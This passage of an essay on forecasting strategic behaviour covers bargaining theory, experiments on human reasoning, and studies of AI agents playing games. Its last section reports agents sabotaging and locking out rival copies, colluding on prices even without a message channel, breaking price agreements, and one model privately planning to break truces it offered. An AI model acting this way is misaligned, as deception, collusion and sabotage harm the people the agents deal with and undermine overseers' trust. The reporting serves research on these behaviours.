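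The same calculation works for any unfair demand. The table shows the acceptance rates at which the proposer would earn exactly $5 on average. The responder should accept slightly less often than the table shows.

| Proposer demands | Responder accepts | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $5.50 | 90.9% | $5.00 | $4.09 |
| $6.00 | 83.3% | $5.00 | $3.33 |
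| $8.00 | 62.5% | $5.00 | $1.25 |
| $9.00 | 55.6% | $5.00 | $0.56 |

This policy is better than giving in, which would reward high demands, and better than refusing every unfair offer, which would make even a small disagreement end in failure. A proposer who knows the policy has no reason to race to commit first, because committing early to a demand for $9 earns no more than making a fair demand.

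Some bargains still fail if the two sides disagree about what is fair. Suppose the proposer thinks $5.50 is its fair share, perhaps because it did extra work, while the responder thinks $5 is fair. The responder will refuse about 9 percent of the time, although neither is trying to exploit the other. An observer who knew what each side considers fair could predict this failure rate, but not which bargains would fail.

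The policy also deters high demands only if the proposer takes it into account. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2023) asks why the responder should be confident of this, since the responder has deliberately chosen a policy that does not depend on the proposer's. The proposer may do the same, hoping that many opponents will yield to a demand that never changes.

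Even a small number of such opponents can make a $9 demand more profitable than a fair one. Suppose most responders accept a $9 demand often enough that it earns $4.90 on average, but 3 percent accept anything. A proposer who can't tell them apart expects about $5.02 from demanding $9 (0.03 × 9 + 0.97 × 4.90), which is more than the $5 from a fair demand. If the other responders accepted only 40 percent of $9 demands, the proposer would need to believe that at least 26 percent of responders accept anything for the $9 demand to be more profitable. But if some proposers have already permanently committed to demanding $9, this harsher policy only makes more bargains fail.

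DiGiovanni also examines a gentler proposal by Yudkowsky. Suppose a player thinks that payoffs of 100 each would be fair. The player could also agree to 98 for itself and 99 for the other side, or to 96 and 98, and so on. Each step leaves both sides worse off, so neither gains by pretending to have a different idea of fairness. If both sides make such a list, they can usually compromise at a small loss instead of fighting.

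The difficulty is getting both sides to take part. Suppose one agent is confident that the other will back down in a fight. If the confident agent joins the procedure, the other no longer has to fear a fight and may demand more, so the confident agent stays out. The other could promise not to raise its demand, but verifying this promise would require knowing what it would have demanded without the procedure.

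Another suggestion is to make agents "updateless", so that they follow whatever plan would have looked best before they learned anything about their opponent. An updateless agent does not have to rush to commit, because it can work out later what it would have wanted to commit to. DiGiovanni agrees that this could prevent thoughtless commitments, such as one that overlooks another reasonable idea of fairness. But two updateless agents will both disregard what they learn about each other's demands, to avoid losing bargaining power. They then face the original game of Chicken again, each acting on initial beliefs that may not match the other's.

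DiGiovanni objects to the claim that capable agents are guaranteed to avoid catastrophic conflict, but he still expects that they probably will. Fair demands are less risky than aggressive ones, because a wider range of agents will accept them.

### A model of bargaining between AI agents

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes what a forecaster would have to track. Two agents, Alice and Bob, want the same resource. Each chooses a bargaining procedure, called a program, that can respond to information about the other agent's program. Their interaction has two phases, separated by the moment T when both agents first know which single program the other has committed to.

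Before T, each agent can do three kinds of things:

- **Commit.** An agent can bind itself to one program, or only to some limits on its choice, such as never accepting less than half. It can also hand its remaining decisions to a successor with certain values.
- **Open or close information channels.** An agent can decide whether to learn about the other's commitments, for example through a server that both trust.
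- **Prepare.** An agent can think for longer, or develop better ways to make and verify commitments.

After T, the programs bargain. Each reports its demand and what it will do if bargaining fails, such as walk away or fight. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource as demanded. If Alice's program demands 50 percent and Bob's demands 70, the demands are incompatible, and each carries out its plan for failure.

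A program can be much more flexible than a fixed demand. In DiGiovanni's example, Alice's program demands everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept that demand. Otherwise, it accepts no less than half and fights if the two programs disagree. An agent using such a program does not have to choose between making an inflexible demand and giving in to whoever commits first.

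The information channels matter because an agent may benefit from being unable to learn something. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet commit to it. Bob might rush to commit to a high demand to influence her. If she visibly closes the channel through which she would learn of his demand, he has less reason to make it. Similarly, a driver in Chicken can put on a blindfold so that the other driver gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel. But the other driver may put on a blindfold too, and then they can easily crash.

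These early choices can decide whether a bargain succeeds, even when the agents, the resource and the payoffs are the same. Suppose Alice commits in January never to accept less than half. Bob has closed his channel, so he doesn't learn of this, and in March he commits to demanding 70 percent. The bargain has already failed by the time they exchange programs in April. If Bob's channel had been open, he might have asked for 50 percent and got it.

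For simplicity, DiGiovanni's model assumes two agents, fully credible commitments and no private information, and it leaves out strategic choices by the agents' developers. But it does not assume that the agents commit at the same time, have fixed abilities, maximize expected payoffs or predict each other correctly. This makes it more realistic than most of the models in earlier sections, but it does not predict how the resource will be divided. An observer may be able to run both programs after T, as in the previous section, but before T the observer has to forecast which commitments the agents will make and what each will choose to know when it makes them.

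### Why an agent might refuse to look

If Bob could read Alice's program before choosing his own, he could always make a compatible demand. DiGiovanni's *Taboo “equilibrium”* explains why he might choose not to read it. Suppose Alice's program is on a trusted server and can tell whether Bob has read it. Alice may think that if Bob reads it before committing, he probably intends to adapt to whatever he finds, so she has a reason to add a clause that demands more if he has read it.

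Suppose Bob expects this clause to raise Alice's demand to $80 out of $100. If he looks, he can ask for $20 and be sure of getting it. If he commits to $50 without looking, he gets $50 if Alice's demand against him is $50 or less, and otherwise nothing. Committing without looking is better for him on average if he thinks the chance of getting the $50 is above 40 percent. If he puts that chance at 60 percent, he will rationally accept a 40 percent risk of getting nothing, even though he could have avoided that risk by looking.

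Bob might instead write a program that asks for $60 but drops to $30 if the two demands are incompatible. Alice then has a reason to add a clause that looks for such programs and demands $70 from them. Against a program that never drops below $60, the most she could get is $40. Bob may therefore prefer the inflexible program, despite the greater risk. A program can avoid this problem by making concessions only to opponents that have not raised their demands in response to its flexibility. Some proposals for safe Pareto improvements use this idea. Such improvements are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were.

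Alice's clauses also carry some risk for her. If Bob looks and then insists on $50 anyway, her demand for $80 makes the bargain fail. The clause helps her only if enough of the agents that look are willing to concede, and agents that followed Yudkowsky's refusal policy would often make it fail. Alice must also find out that Bob has looked, or that his choice depends on hers. If Bob could read her program without leaving a trace, he would have much less reason to stay blind. DiGiovanni's argument therefore shows only that agents may have a reason to remain ignorant. He says that failure is neither inevitable nor required by rationality.

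The remaining hope is that Alice and Bob reason so similarly that they make matching choices without seeing each other's. As the previous section explained, sharing a decision theory doesn't guarantee this. In his 2023 post, DiGiovanni adds that even strong pressure to become a better bargainer may not make agents alike. The best way to bargain depends on the other agents one deals with, whereas many other problems have a single best method that capable agents will tend to find. An agent that has dealt mostly with pushovers will learn to demand more than one that has dealt mostly with stubborn opponents, and both may be very capable.

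### Is equilibrium a good forecast?

DiGiovanni concludes that forecasters shouldn't expect such agents to play a Nash equilibrium. In an equilibrium, each agent's program must be a best response to the one the other agent actually chose. But the agents can choose from a huge range of conditional commitments, so each is likely to be quite uncertain about the other's choice. Game theorists usually defend equilibrium by describing how players could overcome this uncertainty, but these agents may prefer not to. In Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem, players reach equilibrium if they know each other's forecasts, among other things. An agent that expects a worse deal if it learns the other's forecasts has a reason not to learn them.

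Game theorists have a version of equilibrium for uncertain players, called Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Each player may be unsure of the others' private information, such as how much they value a house, but responds optimally to the rules that connect the others' information to their actions. DiGiovanni considers this an improvement but not a solution, because Alice is mainly unsure which rule Bob has chosen.

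Uncertainty alone doesn't prevent an equilibrium, because the agents' beliefs might still be accurate enough. DiGiovanni considers three reasons to think they would be.

The agents might learn to predict each other from past behaviour, as in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. DiGiovanni replies that past behaviour is not enough, because the agents based their earlier decisions on what they then believed about others, and they have since revised those beliefs. The earlier bargains may also have had much lower stakes, or have taken place where a court could enforce the result. This reply is convincing for a single bargain with very high stakes, because Kalai and Lehrer's players repeat the same game forever, while an agent that makes an irrevocable commitment cannot try again.

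This argument is less convincing for routine dealings. If thousands of similar agents play Chicken every day and can see how often the others commit, the share that commits may settle near one half, as in Nash's mass-action account, even if no agent can predict its next opponent.

Rational agents might instead predict each other by introspection, assuming that they all reason in similar ways. DiGiovanni finds it more plausible that agents will fall into several clusters, and that similarity will allow accurate predictions only within a cluster. This seems right, but how much it matters depends on the size of the clusters. If one company's model ran 60 percent of agents and another's ran the rest, 52 percent of random meetings would be between agents with the same model (0.6² + 0.4²). Similarity might then help in about half of all meetings and do little in the other half.

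The last argument is that equilibrium models fit observed behaviour. DiGiovanni replies that people routinely depart from equilibrium, even in games with far fewer strategies than AI agents would have. This rightly puts the burden of proof on those who forecast an equilibrium, but it doesn't show that AI agents will depart from it. They may do so more or less often than people, so only experiments with the agents themselves can settle the question.

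DiGiovanni recommends treating each agent as an individual making a decision under uncertainty, instead of relying on equilibrium. To Alice, Bob's choice is an unknown fact about the world, though what she knows of his goals and rationality helps her guess it. The forecaster asks what each agent is likely to believe about the other and why, and then which option looks best given those beliefs. DiGiovanni warns against shortcuts such as "Bob doesn't want to be exploited," which could lead a forecaster to conclude that Bob will ignore every offer from Alice, including offers that would help him. A forecaster who works through the consequences would have to explain why Bob expects to lose by listening.

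In the Chicken example, this method can firmly predict that both drivers will commit, which a forecaster who assumed equilibrium would never do. A forecaster who knew that each driver put the other's chance of committing at 30 percent would predict the crash with certainty. But beliefs are harder to observe than payoffs, and when a driver puts that chance near one half, even a tiny error about the belief can reverse the forecast. A developer could estimate its own agent's beliefs by running it many times against different opponents, but would usually have to guess the other agent's beliefs.

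## How does human strategic behaviour differ from the theory and from AI agents?

Economists have tested game theory on people for decades, usually paying them according to how well they do. People often depart from equilibrium, but in regular ways, and models of limited reasoning usually predict their choices better than equilibrium does. Economists built these models for people, so they may not fit AI agents.

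### Guessing two thirds of the average

In the guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. The average can't be above 100, so the target can't be above 67. If everyone realizes this, nobody will pick a number above 67, so the target can't be above 44. Each further round of this reasoning lowers the limit by a third, until only 0 is left. Everyone picking 0 is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

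The economist Rosemarie Nagel published an early experiment with this game in 1995, using targets of one half and two thirds of the average. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) reports that none of her subjects chose 0 at first, and only 6 percent chose a number below 10. Their guesses moved towards 0 when they played again knowing the earlier results.

The level-k model explains such first guesses by supposing that people reason only a few steps ahead. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others and picks a number at random, so level-0 guesses average 50. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and guesses two thirds of 50, or about 33. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1 and guesses about 22. A level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)ᵏ, which approaches 0 as k grows but never reaches it.

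In 2004, Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed a variant called the cognitive hierarchy model, in which players at each level best-respond to a mixture of all lower levels instead of only the level just below. The share of players at level k is τᵏe^(−τ)/k!, where τ is the average number of reasoning steps. Camerer and his colleagues found that a τ of 1.5 often predicts people's choices well. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) uses the model as a benchmark.

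With this value, there are 1.5 times as many level-1 players as level-0 players. A level-2 player therefore expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and guesses 26.7.

| Level | Guess in the level-k model | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy | Share of players if τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | random, averaging 50 | random, averaging 50 | 22% |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33% |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 | 25% |
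| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 | 13% |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 | 5% |

In the cognitive hierarchy model, even a player who reasons without limit guesses about 22, because they correctly forecast an average guess of about 33.5 and take two thirds of it. Someone who picked 0 because it is the equilibrium would lose.

The best guess also depends on who is playing. In a 2008 experiment by Brit Grosskopf and Nagel, cited by Alekseenko and colleagues, students in groups of 18 guessed 29 on average, while people attending academic conferences on decision-making guessed 19.

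People also avoid 0 when they don't need to predict anyone else's choice. With only two players, the lower number always wins. If the numbers are 30 and 60, for example, the average is 45 and the target is 30. Picking 0 is therefore at least as good as anything else, whatever the other player does. In the two-player version of Grosskopf and Nagel's experiment, only 10 percent of the students and 37 percent of the conference audience chose 0. So some departures from equilibrium come from misunderstanding the game rather than from doubts about the other players.

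### Refusing free money

People depart from the theory for another reason in the take-it-or-leave-it ultimatum game from the previous section. If both players care only about money, the responder should accept any positive amount, so the proposer should offer as little as possible. In the experiments that Camerer surveyed in his 2003 book *Behavioral Game Theory*, proposers typically offered 40 to 50 percent of the money. Responders rarely refused such offers but refused offers below about 20 percent roughly half the time.

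These refusals make fair offers more profitable than low ones. A proposer who offers $2 out of $10 keeps $8 about half the time, for an average of $4, while one who offers $5 keeps nearly $5 on average. Ordinary people deter greedy demands much as Yudkowsky's refusal policy would, presumably without calculating anything.

A responder who refuses $2 may be reasoning well, because they may value punishing an unfair proposer more than the money. A forecaster who expects them to accept is wrong about the responder's payoffs. In the guessing game, the payoffs are clear, so a forecaster who expects everyone to pick 0 is wrong about how people reason. A forecaster who sees only one surprising choice may not be able to tell which mistake they made.

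### How accurate forecasts of people have become

In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) compared the main theories on 2,416 games with two choices for each player. They recorded 93,460 decisions by several thousand people. Players got no feedback between games and faced a new random opponent each time, so the data show how people approach a game they have not played before.

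Zhu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict what share of people would choose each option, and compared simpler models against it. In these simpler models, players are more likely to choose the better option when its advantage is larger. The probability of choosing A over B is 1/(1 + e^(−ηd)), where d is how much better A looks on average and η measures how strongly players respond to that difference. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, defecting is always better by 1, so the formula predicts that 73 percent of players will defect if η is 1 and 95 percent will if η is 3.

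The table shows what fraction of the neural network's improvement over always predicting an even split each model achieves. The typical errors are the square roots of the mean squared errors in the study's 2024 preprint.

| Forecast | Typical error, in percentage points | Share of the network's improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Always an even split | 30 | 0% |
| Nash equilibrium | 40 | 22% |
| Level-1 reasoning with noise and risk aversion | 15 | 82% |
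| Levels, noise and beliefs that vary by game | 10 | 97% |
| Neural network | 9 | 100% |

Equilibrium gives some idea of which way people lean, and its 22 percent measures this. But it often predicts that everyone will make the same choice when people are divided, so its typical error is larger than the error from always predicting an even split.

The network's forecasts leave little room for improvement, because about 39 people played each game and chance alone would cause a typical error of 6 or 7 percentage points. The network did just as well on 500 new games of the same kind with new players. But these forecasts are for groups, and even someone who knew the exact split in every game could predict one person's choice correctly at most about 80 percent of the time on average.

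The level-1 model falls short mainly because people respond more precisely in some games than in others. Zhu and colleagues found that choices were noisier when a game took more steps of reasoning to solve or had more variable payoffs, and less noisy when one equilibrium gave both players their best possible result. They excluded games without a pure-strategy equilibrium, such as matching pennies, so their results don't show how predictable people are when they have a reason to be unpredictable.

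Manning and Horton tested forecasts on a much more varied set of games. They started from an experiment by Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein in which two players each ask for 11 to 20 shekels and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. In equilibrium, half of the players would ask for 15 or 16. Only 7 percent did, while 62 percent asked for 17 or 18, two or three steps below the maximum.

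In another version, a player who asked for 20 also got the bonus if the other asked for 11. 47 percent of players asked for 19, compared with 12 percent in the original. A forecaster relying on equilibrium would have predicted no difference, because nobody asks for 11 in equilibrium and so the new rule doesn't change it.

To forecast people's choices, Manning and Horton wrote ten instructions for OpenAI's GPT-4o, most of which told it how many steps ahead to reason. They chose the mixture that best reproduced people's choices in the original experiment. It also fitted two variants of the game that they had not used to build it. When they replaced the ten instructions with ones based on historical figures, the mixture that best fitted the original experiment was nearly 90 percent Julius Caesar, and it forecast both variants worse than GPT-4o did without instructions.

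They then combined different rules and payoffs into 883,320 related games and drew 1,500 of them at random. They recruited 4,500 people to play one game each. On average, the mixture gave the choices people actually made:

- 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o did without special instructions
- 1.48 times as much as the cognitive hierarchy model with a τ of 1.5
- 1.38 times as much as a Nash equilibrium chosen by a standard selection procedure
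- 1.22 times as much as a forecast that gave every option the same probability

On these figures, a forecaster would have done better by treating all the options as equally likely than by using the cognitive hierarchy model or equilibrium. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the cognitive hierarchy model, because another value of τ might have fitted these games better. Manning and Horton also added this comparison after preregistering their other tests.

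The mixture's accuracy was modest. Its top prediction matched people's choices 24 percent of the time, compared with about 9 percent for a random guess. Forecasts of people's first moves are therefore very good for groups in a familiar kind of game with thousands of recorded examples, but much less certain when the rules are new.

### Which differences matter for forecasting

Hadfield and Koh warn against simply putting AI agents in place of people in existing economic models. They describe several differences that don't depend on the details of a particular AI system, and these affect forecasting in different ways:

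- Other agents may be able to read an agent's code. As the fourth section described, this makes its moves easier to predict but adds equilibria.
- Developers can copy an agent. An observer who has studied one copy knows a great deal about the others, but the total effect of many copies is harder to predict because they may all make the same mistake. If 1,000 people each have an independent 10 percent chance of an error, there will almost always be 80 to 120 errors. If 1,000 copies share the same flaw, there could be none or 1,000. Hadfield and Koh point to the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.
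- Agents and their owners may be able to edit memories. An agent could decline to record something in order to gain an advantage, or leave messages for its future self. This makes it harder for others to tell from past encounters what the agent now knows. A developer benefits, because resetting the memory makes it possible to test the agent repeatedly from the same starting point.
- Developers can retrain an agent's preferences, and an agent might even change its own for strategic reasons. An agent's record may then describe preferences that it no longer has, which makes forecasting harder for outsiders. Owners often gain by sending a bargainer who is less eager to agree, so Hadfield and Koh fear a race in which everyone's agents become too stubborn to make deals.
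- AI agents have little reputation or shared history. People and companies have legal identities and records that others can check, but similar systems for AI agents are mostly missing, and agents might erase or falsify the records that do exist. This makes forecasting harder and also weakens an agent's incentive to keep its promises.
- An AI agent can reason through many more steps than a person would have the patience for, at little cost. This can make it easier or harder to predict, depending on the game.

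Most of these differences make past behaviour a worse guide to what an unfamiliar agent will do, unless the person facing it can verify its current code, memories and preferences.

### People and language models in the same games

Alekseenko and colleagues had five language models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta play 16 versions of the guessing game, collecting 50 answers from each model in each version. They found that the models generally played closer to equilibrium than the people in the original experiments, and concluded that the models tend to expect more sophisticated opponents than people do.

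A model that overestimates how well people reason can lose to them. If a group of students averages 29, the target is about 19, so a student who guesses 30 beats a model that guesses 5. But a low guess is weak evidence of how a model predicts its opponents will play, because the game is famous and the model may have learned the textbook answer. None of the models identified 0 as the safe choice when there are only two players.

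Models can also underestimate how far ahead people think. Manning and Horton had GPT-4o play the money request game 1,000 times without special instructions, and it asked for 19 shekels 87 percent of the time. Asking for 19 is the best response to someone who naively asks for 20, but most people had thought further ahead. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a model will overestimate or underestimate people by the same amount in every game.

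GPT-4o's answers also varied much less than people's, so the model is easy to predict once sampled but a poor guide to a human population. *Divergent Minds* lists a similar result from a simulated market, where language models differed from each other less than people did.

People also change their play when they know the opponent is a machine. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports that more people chose 0 in the guessing game against language models than against other people. Most of those who explained their choice said they expected the models to reason all the way to 0. The next most common explanation was that the models would be more cooperative. People with high strategic reasoning ability were especially likely to choose 0 against the models. How people treat each other may therefore be a poor guide to how they will treat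 AI agents.

In repeated games, a good player also has to notice patterns. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared people with four language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, in 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 simple programs. Some programs followed a fixed pattern 90 percent of the time, and others looked for patterns in the player's moves and tried to beat the next one.

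A win earned 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Random play, the equilibrium, would average 0.67 points a round, but a player who fully worked out one of the fixed patterns could average more than 2.5. The strongest models won more often than people did, including against more complex opponents.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their scores. They had it search for short programs that could predict each player's next move. The best program for predicting Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a more elaborate model of the opponent than the best program for predicting people. This fits the higher win rate, but they caution that a program that predicts behaviour well may not describe what causes it.

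Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, reached a conclusion less favourable to language models. In rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma, the models used some of the same rules of thumb as people, such as switching moves depending on the last result, but applied them more rigidly and adapted less when the game changed. Even models trained to reason sometimes failed to find a good strategy. The two studies used different set-ups, so the disagreement may come from the models, the opponents or both. Neither study supports a single rule for predicting language models from forecasts of people.

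*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) looks for a general rule across many experiments and concludes that language models are consistently fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people. This is too loose to be much use as a forecast, because these three tendencies can conflict. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, for example, a more cooperative player is further from equilibrium. In one of the studies the paper lists, GPT-4 and other models also did well in games that reward self-interest but poorly in games that require coordination.

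### Are limited reasoners easier to predict?

In the guessing game, limited reasoning makes people harder to predict. If everyone reasoned perfectly and knew that the others did too, they would all choose 0, but people's guesses are spread over much of the range. Limited reasoning also makes the two sellers in the second section harder to predict, because their prices would converge on $20 if they reasoned far enough. When repeated reasoning leads to a single answer, stronger reasoners should be easier to predict, as long as each expects the others to be equally strong.

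Rock-paper-scissors has no such answer, because each move is the best response to another. Wang and colleagues note that people favour rock on the first move. If level-0 players always choose rock, level-1 players choose paper, level-2 players choose scissors and level-3 players choose rock again. An observer who knows a player's level can predict the move, but misjudging the level by one makes the prediction wrong. If the levels are distributed as in the earlier table, 35 percent of players choose rock, 38 percent paper and 27 percent scissors, so an observer who knows only the distribution can barely do better than guess. Players who could reason to any depth would be even harder to predict, and those who reached the equilibrium would choose at random.

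In Chicken, the starting point can matter as much as the depth of reasoning. If level-0 drivers swerve, level-1 drivers go straight and level-2 drivers swerve. If level-0 drivers go straight, the whole pattern reverses. A forecaster with long experience of people's habits may have some idea of their starting points. An AI agent's starting point may depend on its training and instructions, which an outsider often can't see.

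Wang and colleagues' experiment shows that a player who is better at predicting others can still be predictable. The strongest language models won more often than people, yet short programs forecast the language models' moves better than assuming random play did. But the models' opponents were simple programs with exploitable patterns, so the models had limited reason to hide their own patterns. A strong model would have more reason to randomize against another strong model.

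The large studies by Zhu and colleagues and by Manning and Horton don't settle the question either, because they measured how well one can forecast people but didn't test stronger reasoners in the same games. They also recorded only first moves, before anyone could learn from an opponent. They show that people's limits produce regular patterns that a forecaster can use, but they don't show that stronger reasoners would produce fewer.

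## How do current AI agents behave towards one another?

The language models in Wang and colleagues' experiment faced simple programs that had no information about them. Other researchers have had agents built on language models interact directly with each other in software projects, markets and negotiations. These experiments can show which of a game's many equilibria, if any, the agents tend towards, a question theory usually leaves open.

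### Three agents with incompatible instructions

The AI developer Anthropic has a Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous behaviour in the company's Claude models. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which the team told three copies of one model to translate the same Python program, each into a different language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. They worked on separate computers, but the program ran on a fourth computer that all three could change. The team ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

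The situation resembles a three-player game of Chicken. An agent gets its way if the other two give up, but if nobody gives up, the program may never run properly in any language.

Every model soon wrongly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose, when each was only following an instruction like its own. The copies sabotaged each other's work and protected their own, using increasingly aggressive methods. Copies should be able to predict each other well, but an agent that doesn't consider what it would do in the other's position loses this advantage.

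Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

- **Force:** One agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** All but one of the agents gave up.
- **Truce:** All three agreed to stand down or to settle the matter in some other way.
- **No settlement:** The conflict was still going on after four hours.

Most episodes with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or, in dozens of cases, without a settlement. With Mythos 5, a newer and more capable model, 98 percent of episodes (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce, so the true rate for this set-up is very probably above 94 percent. Few forecasts of strategic behaviour are this reliable, but this one holds for only one model. Someone who predicted Mythos 5's behaviour from that of Opus 4.6 would have been wrong in almost every episode.

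The share of episodes that ended in a truce also doesn't show what happened before the truce. Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, often locked the other agents out first, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that a more capable model is not necessarily better at coordinating and can use force more quickly. For an owner whose system can't tolerate even a short lockout, the share of truces is the wrong thing to forecast.

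In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict with a tournament, agreeing to compare how well the program ran in each language and keep the winner. The agent working in Rust proposed an objective test that it expected Rust to win, and reminded itself in its private reasoning not to be seen choosing a measure that favoured it. Alice and Bob had the same problem in the second section, when each preferred a different theory of fair division. In these episodes, the other agents accepted the test and handed over the program when Rust won. An observer who knew the test could have predicted the winner fairly easily. The losing agents' owners might have been unhappy that their agents had agreed to give up the task.

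The experiment used only copies of the same model, so it doesn't show what would happen if a Mythos 5 agent met an Opus 4.6 agent. A model that usually ends up making peace with copies of itself could still lose to a different model that locks it out and never relents.

Agents from different model generations also worked together differently when they had no reason to fight. Anthropic had teams of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a computer game. In the largest teams, agents built on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of their changes, mainly because their agents avoided editing the same files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and completed most of its changes. The choice of model mattered far more than how the prompt organized the team.

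### When agents act alike

In an early version of the game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". The agents could have chosen almost any name, but a forecaster who always guessed this one would have been right 60 percent of the time. Anthropic found the same uniformity in other tasks. When agents were asked to write short stories on any subject, several in different runs chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group was asked to make something impressive, over half the agents chose one of two standard programming projects, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to each other.

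When agents are alike, each one is easier to predict, but the group's outcome can be worse and less certain. Suppose each driver in a game of Chicken swerves half the time. If the drivers choose independently, they crash in a quarter of their meetings and each scores 2 on average. If they are copies that always make the same choice, they crash in half of their meetings and each scores 1.5 on average. Testing drivers one at a time would not reveal this difference, because each driver swerves half the time in both cases.

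In big groups, as the previous section noted, independent errors mostly average out, while a flaw that all the copies share can affect every one of them at once. Even a partial correlation makes a large difference. Suppose that each of n agents has a probability p of making a certain mistake, and that the correlation between any two agents' mistakes is ρ. The share of agents that make the mistake then has a standard deviation of

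√[p(1 − p)(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)].

With 1,000 agents that each have a 10% chance of making a mistake (p = 0.1), the standard deviation of the share that make one is about 1 percentage point if the mistakes are independent and about 16 points if the correlation between them, ρ, is 0.3. When mistakes are correlated like this, increasing the number of agents to a million makes almost no difference, because the term containing ρ does not shrink, so an insurer who relied on averages would risk large losses.

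In one of Anthropic's two examples of such collective failures, agents that could communicate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. In a more varied group, a few players would probably have defected earlier, which an observer could have taken as a warning. When the agents are uniform, the record can show steady cooperation until they all defect.

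In the other example, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they set up automatic requests that repeated 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. This is like a prisoner's dilemma, because each agent gains by asking more often, whatever the others do, but they are all worse off when they all do it. A single agent sending 30 requests a second might have caused no trouble, so a test with one agent might not have revealed the problem.

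These are striking cases, and they do not show how often such failures occur. Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models. It still expects agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

### Price agreements, kept and broken

Anthropic also put three to eight agents in a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers offer the same product and customers buy from the cheapest. All the agents paid the same wholesale price, and each had the goal of maximizing its own profit. In a single round, each seller gains by slightly undercutting the others, so the equilibrium price is roughly the wholesale price.

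Repetition makes higher prices possible. Suppose n sellers agree on a price that earns them a total profit of V per round, shared equally. A seller who undercuts the others by a penny earns almost V once and nothing afterwards, if the others respond with a permanent price war. Keeping the agreement earns V/n in every round, or V/[n(1 − δ)] in total, so sellers have reason to keep it if δ is at least 1 − 1/n. That is two thirds for three sellers and seven eighths for eight. But a permanent price war is also an equilibrium, like constant defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

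When the agents had a private channel for messages, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one argued that a price war would only destroy everyone's margin, and by the third they had agreed on minimum prices. According to Anthropic, they still colluded when it removed every direct channel, using the public list of prices to match each other to the penny. Equal prices alone would not prove collusion, since fierce competition also drives prices together, to just above the wholesale price. A regulator would therefore need to compare prices with costs, because looking only for secret messages could miss the collusion.

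Agents from different developers also quickly proposed price agreements but did not keep them. Inc. Russia describes a test by Andon Labs, which has AI agents run simulated businesses. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 each ran a vending machine on the same imaginary street. They knew that their competitors were AI systems but not which ones.

Each bottle cost the sellers $1.50, and Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15. As soon as the others agreed, Sol charged $2.14. At the agreed price, three sellers with equal sales would each have averaged about 22 cents per customer across the whole market, while undercutting let Sol make 64 cents on every customer it attracted. Opus sold no water that night and matched Sol's price the next day. Sol then demanded that the simulated management punish Opus for breaking the agreement.

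Over six runs, Opus broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one. Dagens' *An AI was put in charge of a simple vending machine* adds that Opus offered truces while planning, in its private reasoning, to break them. Nothing bound Opus to keep its promises, so they were not commitments in the sense of the fifth section. Someone who could read its reasoning could have predicted that it would break the truces, but its competitors saw only the offers.

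Andon Labs' researchers acknowledge that the models knew they were in a simulation, and that the test provides individual observations rather than a firm basis for ranking the models' reliability. The test also does not show that agreements fail because the agents come from different developers. Anthropic's game and the vending test differed in their models, rules and length, and any of these differences might explain why one group kept its prices aligned and the other did not.

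### Five models haggle 15,000 times

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) studied the kind of sale that Myerson and Satterthwaite analysed, in which only the buyer knows the most they will pay and only the seller knows the least they will accept. They tested DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3. Each model played both roles against all five, including itself. Each of the 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 items, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. Only 400 of the items had a price that both sides could accept.

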